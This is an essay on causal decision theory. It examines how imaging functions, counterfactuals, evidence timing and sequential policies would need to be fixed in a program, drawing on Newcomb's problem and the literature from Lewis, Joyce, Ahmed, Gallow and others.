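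The second half of the translation fails for Gallow's photons. Each photon has a 50% chance of passing under both options, so "the first photon passes" and "the second photon passes" both count as unaffected. The resulting partition specifies whether each photon passes, and therefore whether the agent wins the $100. If the agent has credence 0.5 in each option, its plain credence that both photons pass is 0.25. Both options are then valued at $25, whereas the causal probabilities we started from give $41 and $9.

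A better translation groups individual worlds instead of comparing overall probabilities. Two worlds belong to the same group if the imaging function treats them alike for every act. All the worlds in the photon example then form a single group, and the calculation correctly returns $41 and $9. The commenter is therefore nearly right, because in ordinary cases an imaging function already contains a partition of dependency hypotheses. The exceptions are cases like Bill's remote, where one of the groups contains no world where one of the acts is performed. In those cases the imaging function still gives an answer, but that answer can't be calculated from the groups and ordinary conditional credences.

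Since Joyce's formula is invariant, two programmers who have the same credences, utilities and imaging function can't disagree merely because they described the states differently. But they still need to agree on the imaging function, and the formal definition allows many different ones.

A programmer could keep the predictor's accuracy fixed instead of the contents of the box. When she supposes one-boxing, she moves the credence of "two-box, empty" to "one-box, full", because the prediction is right in both worlds, and that of "two-box, full" to "one-box, empty", because it is wrong in both. She does the reverse for two-boxing. All the credence ends up in worlds where the agent does the supposed act, so this is a legitimate imaging function. Joyce's formula then gives $900,000 for one-boxing and $101,000 for two-boxing, whichever states she uses. A causal decision theorist will say that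 she has the counterfactuals wrong, since one-boxing wouldn't have changed what was in the box, but the formula doesn't rule out her imaging function.

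## Which counterfactuals should the program use?

Joyce's formula works equally well with an imaging function that keeps the contents of the opaque box fixed and with one that keeps the predictor's accuracy fixed. The two functions send the credence that has to move to different places:

| Act supposed | Credence moves from | Amount | Contents fixed: to | Accuracy fixed: to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
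| One-boxing | Two-box, full | 0.05 | One-box, full | One-box, empty |
| One-boxing | Two-box, empty | 0.45 | One-box, empty | One-box, full |
| Two-boxing | One-box, full | 0.45 | Two-box, full | Two-box, empty |
| Two-boxing | One-box, empty | 0.05 | Two-box, empty | Two-box, full |

Under the first function, two-boxing is worth $501,000 and one-boxing $500,000. Under the second, one-boxing is worth $900,000 and two-boxing $101,000. Suppose a programmer assigns a fraction s of the moving credence according to the accuracy function and the rest according to the contents function. One-boxing is then worth $500,000 + $400,000 × s, and two-boxing $501,000 − $400,000 × s, so one-boxing is worth more whenever s is above 1/800. Causal decision theorists therefore need a rule that excludes the second function almost completely. They usually appeal to the similarity between worlds, to a ban on backtracking,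 or to what lies outside the agent's influence.

### Similarity between worlds

On Lewis's theory of counterfactuals, as on Stalnaker's, whether a counterfactual is true depends on which worlds count as closest to the actual one. Arif Ahmed explains in *Causal Decision Theory is false* that, by Lewis's standards, the closest worlds where the agent acts differently match the actual world exactly until shortly before the act. Then a "small miracle" occurs, a minor breach of the actual laws, such as the firing of a neuron that did not in fact fire. After that, events follow the actual laws again.

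This excludes the accuracy function. If the agent two-boxes and the opaque box is empty, the closest world in which the agent one-boxes has the same past, including yesterday's prediction, so the box is empty there too. A world with a different prediction would have to diverge from the actual world a day earlier.

A program could apply this rule without a list of causes. *Causal decision theories*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, explains how to work out what would have happened if Lee Harvey Oswald had decided not to shoot Kennedy. We change his decision, keep everything else up to that point the same, and run our model of the world forward from there. A computer can do this if it has a complete physical state of the world and the laws that turn each state into the next. It would even distinguish the predictor from the clerk who hears the agent's choice, because the sound of the agent's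 voice reaches the clerk when the model runs. But the program would need far more input than four worlds with a credence for each.

The rule also doesn't specify when the miracle happens, since "shortly before" the act could mean a second or a minute. Suppose the predictor scans the agent's brain ten seconds before the agent reaches for the boxes, and immediately fills or empties the opaque box. A programmer who puts the miracle one second before the act leaves the scan unchanged and gets the two-boxing figures. A programmer who puts it thirty seconds before lets the scanner pick up the new decision, and gets $900,000 for one-boxing. Lewis could reply that the miracle should come as late as possible, because that preserves more of the actual past. But in the latest possible miracle, the agent's hand jerks towards one box for no reason, which seems a stranger breach of the laws than a slightly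 earlier change of mind. The programmer would have to specify how much extra strangeness to accept for a few more seconds of matching history.

Lewis's published standards may also not have the consequence that everyone relies on. Ahmed cites Adam Elga's argument that they don't, and Huw Price's argument that on these standards the match with the actual past fails at the microscopic level. If either is right, a programmer who implemented the standards themselves could get different counterfactuals from one who implemented the usual summary of them.

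### Backtracking and influence

A more direct approach is to ban backtracking counterfactuals, in which the past would have been different if the present act had been different. Ordinary English allows them. Gallow imagines someone who faced a perfect predictor, took both boxes and left with $1,000. Depending on the interpretation, many people can accept either "if you had one-boxed, you would have been predicted to one-box" or "if you had one-boxed, you would still have been predicted to two-box" as true. Causal decision theorists need the second interpretation. Terry Horgan used the first, but Ahmed says that a theory using it would not deserve to be called causal.

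If the ban only means that the past stays as it was, a program can enforce it by checking when each event happens, but that isn't always enough. In one story, a clerk hears the agent announce its choice, then fills the opaque box or leaves it empty an hour after the choice was made. In another, the clerk acts at the same time but has only a sealed prediction from the day before. Each clerk makes the box match the agent's choice 90% of the time. The credences and times are the same in both stories, but one-boxing should be worth $900,000 in the first and $500,000 in the second. To tell the stories apart, the program needs causal information about what each clerk responds to.

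Gallow's description of causal counterfactuals handles both clerks. These counterfactuals hold fixed everything except the choice and whatever it causally influences. Skyrms's rule of holding fixed what lies outside the agent's influence does the same. The rule removes the ambiguity, but only if the programmer already has a list of what the agent can influence.

Fusco's *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist* states the requirement as a test. If the agent is certain that a state is causally independent of its acts, imaging on an act must leave the state's probability unchanged. The accuracy function fails because it raises the probability of a full box from 0.5 to 0.9. The test would be simple to code, but it takes causal independence as an input and applies only when the agent is certain of it.

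An agent who isn't certain which causal story is true can average the results, weighted by its credence in each. The break-even point is again 1/800. If the agent is more confident than that that it faces the clerk who heard its announcement, rather than the predictor, causal decision theory recommends one-boxing. A small error in the causal input can therefore reverse the advice. But the input need not be circular, because we could find out what a clerk responds to by watching what he does after different announcements, without first deciding which act is rational.

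### Ties

Ranking worlds by similarity can also leave several tied for closest. Shaffer (2009), in *Decision Theory, Intelligent Planning and Counterfactuals*, notes that Lewis's original definition of imaging assumed a single closest world, and repeats an example of Quine's that makes this hard to believe. If the French composer Bizet and the Italian composer Verdi had been compatriots, they might both have been French or both Italian, so it seems wrong to say either that they would both have been Italian or that they wouldn't.

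An imaging function can divide the credence between tied worlds, but a programmer has to decide how. If each world gets an equal share, the answer can again depend on how finely the programmer describes the possibilities, even though Joyce's formula doesn't. Suppose an agent can pay $50 to press a button that opens one of two doors. There is $90 behind the left door and nothing behind the right, and neither the facts nor the chances settle which would open. With one world for each door, the average prize is 0.5 × $90 = $45, so the agent should refuse. But another programmer might distinguish a world where the left door opens quickly from one where it opens slowly. If all three worlds are equally close, the left door gets two thirds of the credence and the average prize is $60, so the agent should pay.

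Gallow's recipe can avoid this by dividing the credence among the tied worlds in proportion to how likely the agent already thinks each one is. If a world is split in two, the two parts divide its share. The recipe is undefined if the agent had no credence in any of the tied worlds, because there are no proportions to use.

If a world with the same box contents and a world with the same predictor accuracy were equally close, and the program divided the credence equally between them, one-boxing would be worth $700,000 and two-boxing $301,000, so the program would one-box. To get two-boxing, the contents must matter more to closeness than the accuracy does, and an intuitive sense of overall resemblance doesn't guarantee that.

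### Shaffer's regress

Shaffer's main objection is that nobody has found a coherent way to assign probabilities to the counterfactuals an agent needs. He begins with Leonard Savage's example of a cook who has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth that may be rotten. On Shaffer's figures, breaking the sixth egg into a saucer and throwing the egg away each have an expected utility of 3.5 under ordinary causal laws. He then imagines odd laws under which a rotten egg completes a good omelette and a sixth good egg ruins it. Under these laws, the expected utility of using the saucer falls to 2.5 and that of throwing the egg away rises to 4. The cook's credence that the egg is good is still 0.5, so she also needs probabilities for claims about what each act would lead to.

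According to Shaffer, these probabilities can't in general be ordinary conditional probabilities, because Lewis proved that, except in trivial languages, no conditional has a probability that always equals the conditional probability. Shaffer also rejects Gibbard and Harper's attempt to recover the equality for some decisions, because it assumes that if "A would lead to C" is false, then "A would lead to not-C" is true. The composers are a counterexample to that assumption.

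That leaves imaging, which Lewis described as the smallest revision of the agent's credences that makes an act A certain. Shaffer argues that this starts a regress. The agent never makes the revision, so to find the new credences it must judge what it would believe if it were certain of A. But "if I were certain of A, I would believe such-and-such" is another counterfactual, and the agent needs a probability for it too. Finding that probability by imaging requires knowing what it would believe if it were certain that it was certain of A, and so on forever.

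This regress doesn't arise, because the imaging formula doesn't require a prediction of the agent's future beliefs. To find the causal probability that the box is full if the agent one-boxes, the program only has to add the 0.05 that the imaging function moves from "two-box, full" to the 0.45 already in "one-box, full". On Shaffer's reading, conditional probability would face the same regress, since we could say that P(full | one-box) depends on what the agent would believe if it learned that it was one-boxing, but in practice we just divide 0.45 by 0.5. If the agent is unsure which imaging function is right, it can average over the candidates in one further step, so the uncertainty doesn't restart the regress.

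Shaffer has a stronger case when he says that nobody has adequately explained what counts as a minimal revision. Both functions in the table above make the supposed act certain. Besides the act, the contents function changes whether the predictor was right, and the accuracy function changes whether the box is full, so each makes two changes. If we count the prediction as a separate feature, the contents function makes fewer changes, so which revision is smaller depends on which features the programmer lists.

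Shaffer concludes that researchers in artificial intelligence should look beyond decision theory, to simple rules of thumb that agents can use without evaluating counterfactuals. He accepts that decision-theoretic programs often do well when programmers give them the causal structure of a simple environment, but he thinks this success is less impressive than it looks, because real agents have to act before they know that structure. His complaint about how agents learn is reasonable, but it also suggests that the calculation is well defined once the causal information is available.

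### A bet on the past

The rule of keeping the past and allowing a small miracle causes trouble in a deterministic world, where the laws and the complete state of the world at one time determine everything that happens later. McNamara explains in *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism* that, on the standard theory of counterfactuals, if anything in the present of such a world were different, either something would violate the laws or the distant past would have been different.

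Ahmed turns this into a bet. Billy has a slip of paper with a proposition P written on it, and he offers Suzie a choice of two bets on whether P is true:

| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | +$10 | −$1 |
| Bet 2 | +$1 | −$10 |

P is the proposition that the world was long ago in a state that, given the actual laws, guarantees that Suzie now takes Bet 2. Ahmed picks Christmas Day, 10 million BC, to make sure the date is remote enough. Suzie is certain that determinism is true but regards herself as free to take either bet.

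She therefore gives credence to only two kinds of world. In one she takes Bet 2, P is true, and she wins $1. In the other she takes Bet 1, P is false, and she loses $1. Suppose she gives each a credence of 0.5. A program that holds the past fixed also holds P fixed. When it supposes Bet 1, it moves the credence of the Bet 2 worlds to worlds where P is still true but a small miracle makes her take Bet 1 and win $10. The results are:

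- Bet 1: 0.5 × $10 + 0.5 × (−$1) = $4.50
- Bet 2: 0.5 × $1 + 0.5 × (−$10) = −$4.50

Bet 1 comes out $9 ahead whatever credence Suzie has in P. A program that holds the laws fixed has to change the distant past instead. It makes P false when it supposes that Suzie takes Bet 1 and true when it supposes that she takes Bet 2, so Bet 1 is worth −$1 and Bet 2 is worth $1. Both programs use the same formula and credences.

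Ahmed thinks it is obvious that Suzie should take Bet 2. Anyone who takes Bet 1 is certain to lose $1, and a bookie could offer it to her repeatedly. He reports that everyone he tried the example on, in seminars and pubs, preferred Bet 2. This included causal decision theorists, who insisted that their theory didn't really recommend Bet 1. This was not a systematic survey, but it suggests that people who defend two-boxing can still find Bet 1 hard to accept.

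Causal decision theorists can't just have the program hold the laws fixed. Imagine a Newcomb predictor who calculates the agent's choice perfectly from the laws and yesterday's state of the world. If the agent in fact two-boxes, then a world with the same laws where it one-boxes must have been different yesterday, so the prediction is different and the box is full. Holding the laws fixed gives the attractive answer to Suzie, but here it makes the program recommend one-boxing, which causal decision theorists consider the wrong answer to the problem they built their theory to solve.

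Some philosophers would instead change the causal facts given to the program. On the agency theory of causation, developed by Peter Menzies and Huw Price, a cause is roughly something we could use to control its effect. The correlation between Suzie's act and the distant past persists even if we treat her act as under her control, so on this theory her act influences the past. A program with this causal input would choose Bet 2. Ahmed objects that if determinism is true, the theory makes every human action a cause of its own causes, which he finds too much to believe.

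In *Counterfactual Decision Theory*, Hedden (2023) accepts that under determinism either the laws or the past depends counterfactually on what we do, but denies that our acts cause either to be different. A program that tracks counterfactuals could then give different answers from one that tracks causes. Gallow rejects both counterfactuals if we read them causally. He says that if someone persuaded him that the laws would have been different had he chosen otherwise, he would conclude that his choice influenced the laws. On his view, counterfactual dependence and causal influence still match, but under determinism no ordinary possible world has the same laws, the same past and a different act. An imaging function that respected both of Gallow's denials would therefore have to do more than move credence between ordinary possible worlds.

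Denying determinism may not avoid the problem either. Ahmed describes chancy laws that make a state of the distant past, Q, 20% likely given one act and 80% likely given another. The first act pays $3 if Q holds and loses $1 if it doesn't, while the second pays $1 if Q holds and loses $3 if it doesn't. Agents who choose the first act lose 20 cents on average, and those who choose the second gain 20 cents, but a program that holds the past fixed values the first act $2 higher. This version is less embarrassing for causal decision theorists than Suzie's bet, because it resembles a Newcomb problem with an 80% accurate predictor, where they already accept that the better act can be evidence of a worse outcome.

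### A bet on the laws

Holding the past fixed also distorts bets on the laws of nature. *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* (Williamson and Sandgren 2021) says that, under causal decision theory as it stands, people should deny Newtonian physics however confident they are that it is true.

For example, suppose someone offers an agent $100 for saying correctly whether a deterministic theory D is true. The agent has credence 0.99 in D and thinks it is equally likely to say yes or no, whether or not D is true. In the worlds where D is true and the agent says no, saying yes would have taken a small miracle that broke D's laws, so D would have been false and "yes" would have been wrong. "Yes" therefore wins only in the worlds where D is true and the agent actually says yes, which have a total credence of 0.495. "No" also wins in those worlds, because D would have been false if the agent had said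 no. It wins in the worlds where D is already false too, which have a credence of 0.01.

So "yes" is worth $49.50 and "no" is worth $50.50. The gap narrows as the agent becomes more confident of D, but "no" is still worth more as long as the agent has any doubt. A program that held the laws fixed would value "yes" at $99 and "no" at $1.

Fusco reports a proof by Elga that no cleverer method of supposing an act can remove the conflict with Newcomb's problem. Let H say that the world began in a state from which D predicts that the agent will raise her hand. The agent is confident of D and may face either of two problems:

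- In the bet on the laws, raising her hand wins a prize if D is true, and keeping it down wins the same prize if D is false.
- In the Newcomb problem, she gets $1,000,000 if H is true, whatever she does, and another $1,000 if she keeps her hand down.

Causal decision theorists want her to raise her hand in the bet on the laws and keep it down in the Newcomb problem. She should raise it in the bet only if she thinks D is more likely to be true, supposing she raises her hand, than to be false, supposing she keeps it down. But if she raises her hand and D is true, H must be true as well. And if she keeps it down and H is true, D must be false. So H is more likely supposing she raises her hand than supposing she keeps it down.

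That is enough to make her one-box in some version of the Newcomb problem. If the difference is ten percentage points, for example, raising her hand brings in an extra $100,000 on average, far more than the $1,000 bonus for keeping it down. If the difference is tiny, we can make the bonus smaller.

The proof depends only on which combinations of D, H and the act are possible, so it covers every imaging function that moves credence between possible worlds. A causal decision theorist has to give up one of the two verdicts, let the agent's credences differ between the problems, or stop using such an imaging function to evaluate acts.

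### What the replies would put in the program

One defence is that Suzie has no decision to make. *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision* (Sandgren and Williamson 2020) attributes a careful version of it to Joyce. He doesn't say that determinism rules out choice in general. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella can use "rain" and "no rain" as her states, and neither settles what she will do. But Suzie's payoffs depend on P, and whether P is true settles which bet she takes. Joyce regards thinking about such a problem as working out what one will do, not choosing. A program that followed his view would check whether each state leaves only one act possible, and if so it would return no recommendation.

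Sandgren and Williamson object that some problems would pass this check and still go wrong. In one of their examples there are three acts, and each of three possible states rules out a different one:

| | State 1 (rules out A) | State 2 (rules out B) | State 3 (rules out C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act A | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Act B | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Act C | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Every state leaves two acts possible, so the agent has a real choice. If the agent thinks the states equally likely, A has an expected value of about 33 under standard causal decision theory, and the other acts have about 7. But A's payoff is 100 only in the state that rules A out, and zero in the other states.

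Under their own proposal, Selective Causal Decision Theory, the program still uses counterfactuals that hold the past fixed, but for each act it first discards the dependency hypotheses on which doing that act would break the laws. It then rescales the agent's credences in the remaining hypotheses to add up to 1 and calculates expected utility as usual. In the three-act example, A is now worth 0, while B and C are worth 10 each. In Suzie's case, the program discards P when it evaluates Bet 1 and not-P when it evaluates Bet 2, so Bet 1 is worth −$1 and Bet 2 is worth $1. With an ordinary, fallible predictor, the program discards nothing, so it recommends two-boxing.

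The reason for the filter is that it is futile to aim at an outcome that would require breaking the laws. Sandgren and Williamson describe Simone, who is 99% confident of a fact about the past that, together with the laws, guarantees she won't accept a certain bet. The bet wins a $10,000 car if the fact holds and loses $10 if it doesn't. If a program holds the past fixed, it calculates the value of accepting as 0.99 × $10,000 − 0.01 × $10 = $9,899.90, even though anyone in her position who does accept will lose $10. The filter removes the outcome in which she accepts and wins the car, leaving only the $10 loss.

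Elga's proof still applies to the filtered theory. Suppose the agent has credence 0.99 in D and thinks H is 50% likely whether or not D is true. If the program treats each combination of D and H as a dependency hypothesis, it recommends betting on D, as intended. But in the Newcomb problem it assigns a value of about $990,000 to raising her hand and about $11,000 to keeping it down, so it recommends one-boxing. Solomon also doubts that the proposal can deliver two-boxing in every Newcomb problem, in *Causal Decision Theory, Two-Boxing, and Deliberation-Compatibilism*.

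A programmer would also need to know how sure the agent must be before the filter applies. Suppose Suzie is only 99% confident that P guarantees Bet 2 and that its falsity guarantees Bet 1. If the filter requires certainty, the program keeps all four outcomes and chooses Bet 1, but if 99% confidence is enough, it chooses Bet 2. Sandgren and Williamson discuss both options and leave the question open, so two programs could implement their theory faithfully and choose different bets.

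Fusco keeps the standard theory and replies that the agent need not have the same credences in Elga's two problems by the time she acts. When she learns what the prizes are, she may become more confident that she will do one of the acts, which changes her credence in H. In the bet on the laws, she can become confident that she will raise her hand and that H is true, while in the Newcomb problem she can become confident that she will keep it down and that H is false. Combining the two problems into one adds their prizes together, and then neither act is better in every state unless the bonus for keeping her hand down is bigger than the prize for betting correctly on D.

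When Fusco's program supposes an act, it would leave unchanged the probability of anything the agent is certain she can't influence. It would also revise the agent's credences about her own choice as she deliberates. This doesn't help with Suzie's original bet, because if she is certain that she can't influence the distant past, Bet 1 stays $9 ahead however her credences change. In some problems, the program would also let the agent settle on either of two acts, since each looks best once she is confident she will do it. It could return both acts as permissible, but would need another rule to choose between them.

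## What evidence should the probabilities already include?

Every causal formula starts from the agent's credences, which depend on what it has learned. An agent who has glimpsed the inside of the opaque box in Newcomb's problem should use what it saw. But the rule "use all your evidence" doesn't specify when to use it, and two programmers who agree on the imaging function can get different answers if they update on the same evidence at different stages of the calculation.

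### Updating first or supposing first

Let P be the agent's credences before it learns some evidence E. A program can condition on E and then image on an act A, or it can image first and condition afterwards. The credence that a world w ends up with is then

- Update, then suppose: Σ P(v | E) × I(v, A, w), where v runs through all the worlds
- Suppose, then update: Pᴬ(w | E)

Gallow, in *Decision and foreknowledge*, treats the first order as orthodox causal decision theory and attributes the second to Christopher Hitchcock.

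The two orders agree if supposing the act never moves credence into or out of E. Then Pᴬ(E) equals P(E), and worlds where E holds receive credence only from one another, so both orders give the same sum divided by the same number. For example, if the agent has seen that the opaque box is full, one-boxing is worth $1,000,000 and two-boxing $1,001,000 on either order. Gallow proves that the orders agree whenever the evidence concerns nothing causally downstream of the act, and nearly all the evidence people ever have is of this kind.

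Updating before supposing can give a different result from supposing before updating if the evidence is about something the act affects. Suppose an oracle who sees the future tells Newcomb's agent that the prediction will turn out to be right. A program that updates first discards the two worlds where the prediction is wrong, which leaves credence 0.5 in "one-box, full" and 0.5 in "two-box, empty". It then images with the contents of the box held fixed, so two-boxing comes out $1,000 ahead. To evaluate one-boxing, a program that supposes first gives "one-box, full" and "one-box, empty" 0.5 each. It then uses the oracle's report to eliminate the second, which makes one-boxing worth $1,000,000. By the same steps, two-boxing is worth $1,000.

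Gallow gives an example without a predictor. Santa has left gifts for the agent and her sister, one containing a toy and the other coal. The agent has to put a decorative sticker on one of the gifts, and the oracle announces that the gift she picks will contain the toy. If the program updates first, it doesn't matter where the sticker goes, because a sticker can't change what Santa packed. In Hitchcock's order, she is certain to get the toy if she puts the sticker on her own gift and the coal if she puts it on her sister's.

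Gallow prefers the first answer. He imagines the sister paying $90 to put the sticker on her own gift while someone who can see inside both gifts watches. Whatever that person sees, the $90 seems wasted. Someone on Hitchcock's side can reply that, with a reliable oracle, people who put the sticker on their own gift get the toy. This is the same argument as in Newcomb's problem, except that here both sides accept the same imaging function.

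Hitchcock's order also requires the programmer to separate the agent's evidence from its prior credences. Suppose the agent has always been certain that the predictor is infallible. One programmer might assign zero credence in P to worlds where the prediction is wrong, while another might include "the prediction is right" in E. The two agents make the same choice if the program updates first, but if it updates last, the first two-boxes and the second one-boxes, even though both are certain of the same things.

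If the program updates first, its evidence can't include the act under evaluation. Fusco argues in *The Gibbard-Harper Collapse Lemma for Counterfactual Decision Theory* that once an agent updates on an act, its credences in counterfactuals about that act equal ordinary conditional probabilities. If a program conditioned on one-boxing before it looked up the credence in "if I one-boxed, the box would be full", it would find 0.9 instead of 0.5, and so would be running evidential decision theory written in causal notation.

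### A report from the future

Even if everyone updates on their evidence first, the standard formulas can give different answers when that evidence is about the future. Suppose an agent is offered a bet that gains 80 cents if a fair coin lands heads and loses $1 otherwise. Before the agent decides, a trusted seer reports that the coin will land heads, and the agent becomes certain that it will.

Lewis's formula averages the results of betting by the agent's ordinary conditional credences within each dependency hypothesis. After the report, these credences all go to winning, so the bet is worth a gain of $0.80. A programmer who images according to the coin's chance instead divides every world's credence equally between heads and tails. This includes the worlds where the coin does land heads, so the imaging function throws away what the seer said. The bet is then worth

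0.5 × $0.80 − 0.5 × $1 = −$0.10

and the agent turns down money it is certain to win. The same function can also make an agent take a bet it is certain to lose. In Gallow's version, the bet costs $50 and pays $150 on heads, and the oracle foretells tails. Imaging by chance still values the bet at +$25.

The seer's report is inadmissible evidence because it is about how the toss comes out, so the agent can be right to feel certain of heads while knowing that the chance is 50%. Lewis's formula uses the agent's credences and the rival program uses the chances, so they give different answers when the credences differ from the chances.

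Gallow describes Lewis as effectively using chances for his imaging function. This simplification is harmless when the evidence is ordinary, but a program based on it would refuse the seer's bet, while a program based on Lewis's formula as written would accept it. Lewis set such cases aside, so his intentions don't settle which program is right.

One way to save the chance-based program is to change the chance it uses. Gallow reports that Ned Hall, Christopher Meacham and Jack Spencer hold that if the agent really knows how the coin will land, the chance of that result is higher than 50%. If the program uses a chance of 100% for heads, it values the bet at $0.80.

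Gallow keeps the chance at 50% and changes the imaging function. He relies on an observation by the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser. If you refuse a bet on heads, and the coin is then tossed and lands heads, "If you had taken the bet, you would have won" seems certain, not 50% likely. Gallow concludes that when we suppose an act, we should hold fixed every fact causally independent of it, even facts settled by chance. Betting doesn't affect the toss, so the coin still lands heads when the program supposes the bet, and the bet is worth $0.80.

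Centring alone would not be enough, because it only constrains the function at worlds where the agent already bets. At other worlds, the function could still use the 50% chance. If c is the agent's credence that it will bet, the bet would be worth $0.80 × c − $0.10 × (1 − c), which is negative when c is below 1/9. An agent that confident of refusing would be advised to refuse, even though it knows the coin will land heads.

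### When the act affects what the seer saw

Gallow's rule settles the coin bet because betting has no effect on the coin. It settles less in the Pauper's Problem, where a pauper has to go into battle tomorrow and can spend his life savings on armour. His chance of surviving is 90% with armour and 10% without. An oracle tells him that he will survive. In Gallow's version, surviving is worth 11 to him if he keeps his savings and 10 if he spends them, while dying is worth 1 if he keeps them and 0 if he spends them.

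The table compares three programs that all update on the oracle's report first, with c now standing for the pauper's credence that he will buy the armour:

| Program | Gain from the seer's bet | Buy armour | Don't buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lewis's formula as written | $0.80 | 10 | 11 |
| Imaging by chance | −$0.10 | 9 | 2 |
| Gallow's imaging function | $0.80 | 9 + c | 11 − 9c |

Under Lewis's formula, the pauper should save his money because he is certain to live either way, but under imaging by chance he should buy the armour, just as if he had never met the oracle.

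Huw Price concludes from cases like these, as Gallow reports it, that an agent causally controls even past events that are correlated with her choice, so putting the sticker on her own gift would cause Santa to have packed the toy in it. A program based on this view would presumably work out what the agent can control from its conditional credences after the report. It would then put the sticker on the agent's own gift, accept the seer's bet and save the pauper's money. But in Newcomb's problem, yesterday's prediction is also correlated with the agent's choice, so the program will one-box unless Price's view excludes that correlation.

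Adam Bales argues that the Pauper's Problem is no threat to causal decision theory, because different imaging functions can produce whichever verdict one prefers. This is a good defence against the objection that the theory gives the wrong advice. But this flexibility is a problem for a programmer, because on Bales's approach someone has to choose the imaging function before the program can advise the pauper.

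Gallow objects that the two functions Bales uses to get firm verdicts lead to bad choices in other cases. Gallow's own program would use a single function throughout. This function holds fixed whatever the act doesn't influence, leaves credence unchanged in worlds where the agent already does the act, and uses the chances for everything else. In the Pauper's Problem, the program recommends armour if c is above 0.2 and no armour if c is below 0.2.

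Gallow defends these valuations by imagining a friend who knows what the pauper ends up doing. If the pauper buys the armour and survives, it probably saved his life. If he doesn't buy it and survives, buying it would have wasted his savings. Either way, the friend should think the pauper made the better choice. Gallow considers it a flaw that the advice depends on what the agent expects to do, but he points out that causal decision theory has this flaw even without oracles.

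Reuben Stern proposes another rule. The program conditions on ordinary evidence but includes foreknowledge in what it supposes. To evaluate an act A, it supposes that the agent does A and the foretold event still occurs. Gallow tests this rule on a choice between a guaranteed $1 and a guaranteed $100, where the oracle says that the agent will take the $100. To evaluate taking the $1, the program would have to suppose that the agent takes only the $1 and also takes the $100.

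The program can avoid this by supposing the foretold event first and the act second, so that the act overrides the event. It then correctly values the $1 at $1. But if the oracle instead says that the agent will be $100 richer in ten minutes, supposing that the agent takes the $1 doesn't override this, so the program values both options at $100. An agent who understands the choice learns the same thing from either announcement, and a program that conditioned on the report would treat them alike. Stern's rule makes the advice depend on the oracle's wording, or on a further rule about which consequences of a report count as foreknowledge.

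### Single acts or whole policies

An agent that makes a series of choices collects evidence as it goes, including its own earlier acts. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2018) defines programs for this situation. At each step t, up to a fixed final step, the agent performs an act aₜ and receives an observation eₜ with utility u(eₜ). The agent has a probability model μ of its observations, its own acts and a hidden state s, such as the contents of a box. A policy is a rule that picks the next act for every possible history h of acts and observations.

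All their definitions calculate the value of an act under a policy in the same way:

V(h, aₜ) = Σ p(eₜ) × [u(eₜ) + V(h, aₜ, eₜ)]

The sum runs over the possible observations, and the last term is the value of continuing with the policy afterwards. The theories differ only in the probability p(eₜ):

- Action-evidential theory conditions on the history and the next act.
- Policy-evidential theory conditions on the agent's planned later acts as well.
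- Causal theory conditions on the history but intervenes on the next act, so the act is no evidence about the hidden state.

The two evidential programs can recommend different actions. In one example, half of all agents have a parasite that makes them keen to pet kittens. The agent can see a doctor who removes the parasite, which lowers its utility by 4. If it skips the doctor, it may fall ill, which lowers its utility by 10, or meet a kitten, which it would enjoy petting. Both programs recommend not petting the kitten, since petting it is a sign of infection. The action-evidential program assigns skipping the doctor an expected utility of about −4.3, which is worse than −4, so it recommends the doctor. The policy-evidential program already counts the plan not to pet as evidence that the agent is healthy. It assigns skipping the doctor about −3.5, so it recommends skipping.

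Everitt and colleagues conclude that causal theory has only one natural extension, while evidential theory has two. They prove that intervening on the agent's whole future policy gives the next observation the same probability as intervening on the next act alone. This is because the later acts come too late to affect that observation, and acts set by intervention carry no evidence about the hidden state.

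Another question is whether the program should choose its policy before it observes anything or decide again after each observation. Everitt and colleagues require the policy to pick the best act at every history, judged from that point. This matters if Newcomb's agent can look inside the opaque box before choosing. With a 99% accurate predictor, looking and then one-boxing regardless has a policy-evidential value of $990,000, the same as one-boxing without looking. But after looking, the agent would prefer to take both boxes, so the requirement rules out looking and then one-boxing, and the evidential program chooses not to look. The causal program is indifferent to looking, because it values two-boxing at $501,000 either way.

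Everitt and colleagues implemented all three theories in code, which is good evidence that causal decision theory can be a definite algorithm once it is given a model. But their definition includes a choice that another programmer might make differently. When the calculation moves on a step, the program adds the act it has just considered to the history and conditions on it from then on.

Suppose Newcomb's agent chooses at step 1 but isn't paid until step 2. The program values one-boxing by looking ahead to a history in which it has one-boxed, where the 90% predictor makes the probability of a full box 0.9. One-boxing is then worth $900,000 and two-boxing $101,000, so the causal program takes one box just because the payment is late. Their two-step examples don't show this because the first act in each carries no information about the hidden state.

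A programmer could avoid the problem by intervening on the whole plan and never conditioning on acts the agent is only considering. This restores the values of $500,000 and $501,000, but the agent may then abandon its own plans. Suppose it can buy a $70 ticket before the payment that pays $100 if the box is full. When the agent evaluates a plan that includes one-boxing, it values the ticket at $50 and plans not to buy it. After one-boxing, it has credence 0.9 that the box is full and wants to buy the ticket. Each version fits the idea of a causal agent that learns as it goes, so the theory can be extended in more than one way.

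The proof that intervening on acts is equivalent to intervening on policies also depends on what "policy" means. For Everitt and colleagues, intervening on a policy means setting each of its acts. If the predictor had read the agent's source code, a programmer might instead treat the code as a cause of both the prediction and the choice. Intervening on the code before the prediction would then change what the predictor does, while intervening on the act would not.

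Everitt and colleagues' most important assumption is that the agent already has an accurate model with a causal graph. They show that the causal program's choice can change when uncertainty is moved out of the model's hidden state. In Newcomb's problem, a modeller could drop the hidden state "full or empty" and treat the contents as a random result that follows the choice, with a full box 90% likely after one-boxing and 10% likely after two-boxing. The probabilities of all the acts and observations stay the same, so both evidential programs behave as before, but the causal program switches to one-boxing. Everitt and colleagues let the modeller decide which uncertainty belongs in the hidden state, and they leave a general principle for deciding this as an open question.

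## Does the agent's belief about its own choice count?

The causal values in Newcomb's problem, $500,000 for one-boxing and $501,000 for two-boxing, depend on the agent starting with credence 0.5 in each act. If its credence that it will one-box is q, its credence that the box is full is 0.9 × q + 0.1 × (1 − q), so one-boxing could be worth anything from $100,000 to $900,000. Two-boxing is always worth $1,000 more, so q doesn't affect the advice here, but in other problems it does. In those problems, two programmers who agree on the imaging function and on how to use outside evidence can still get different answers if they give the agent different starting credences in its acts.

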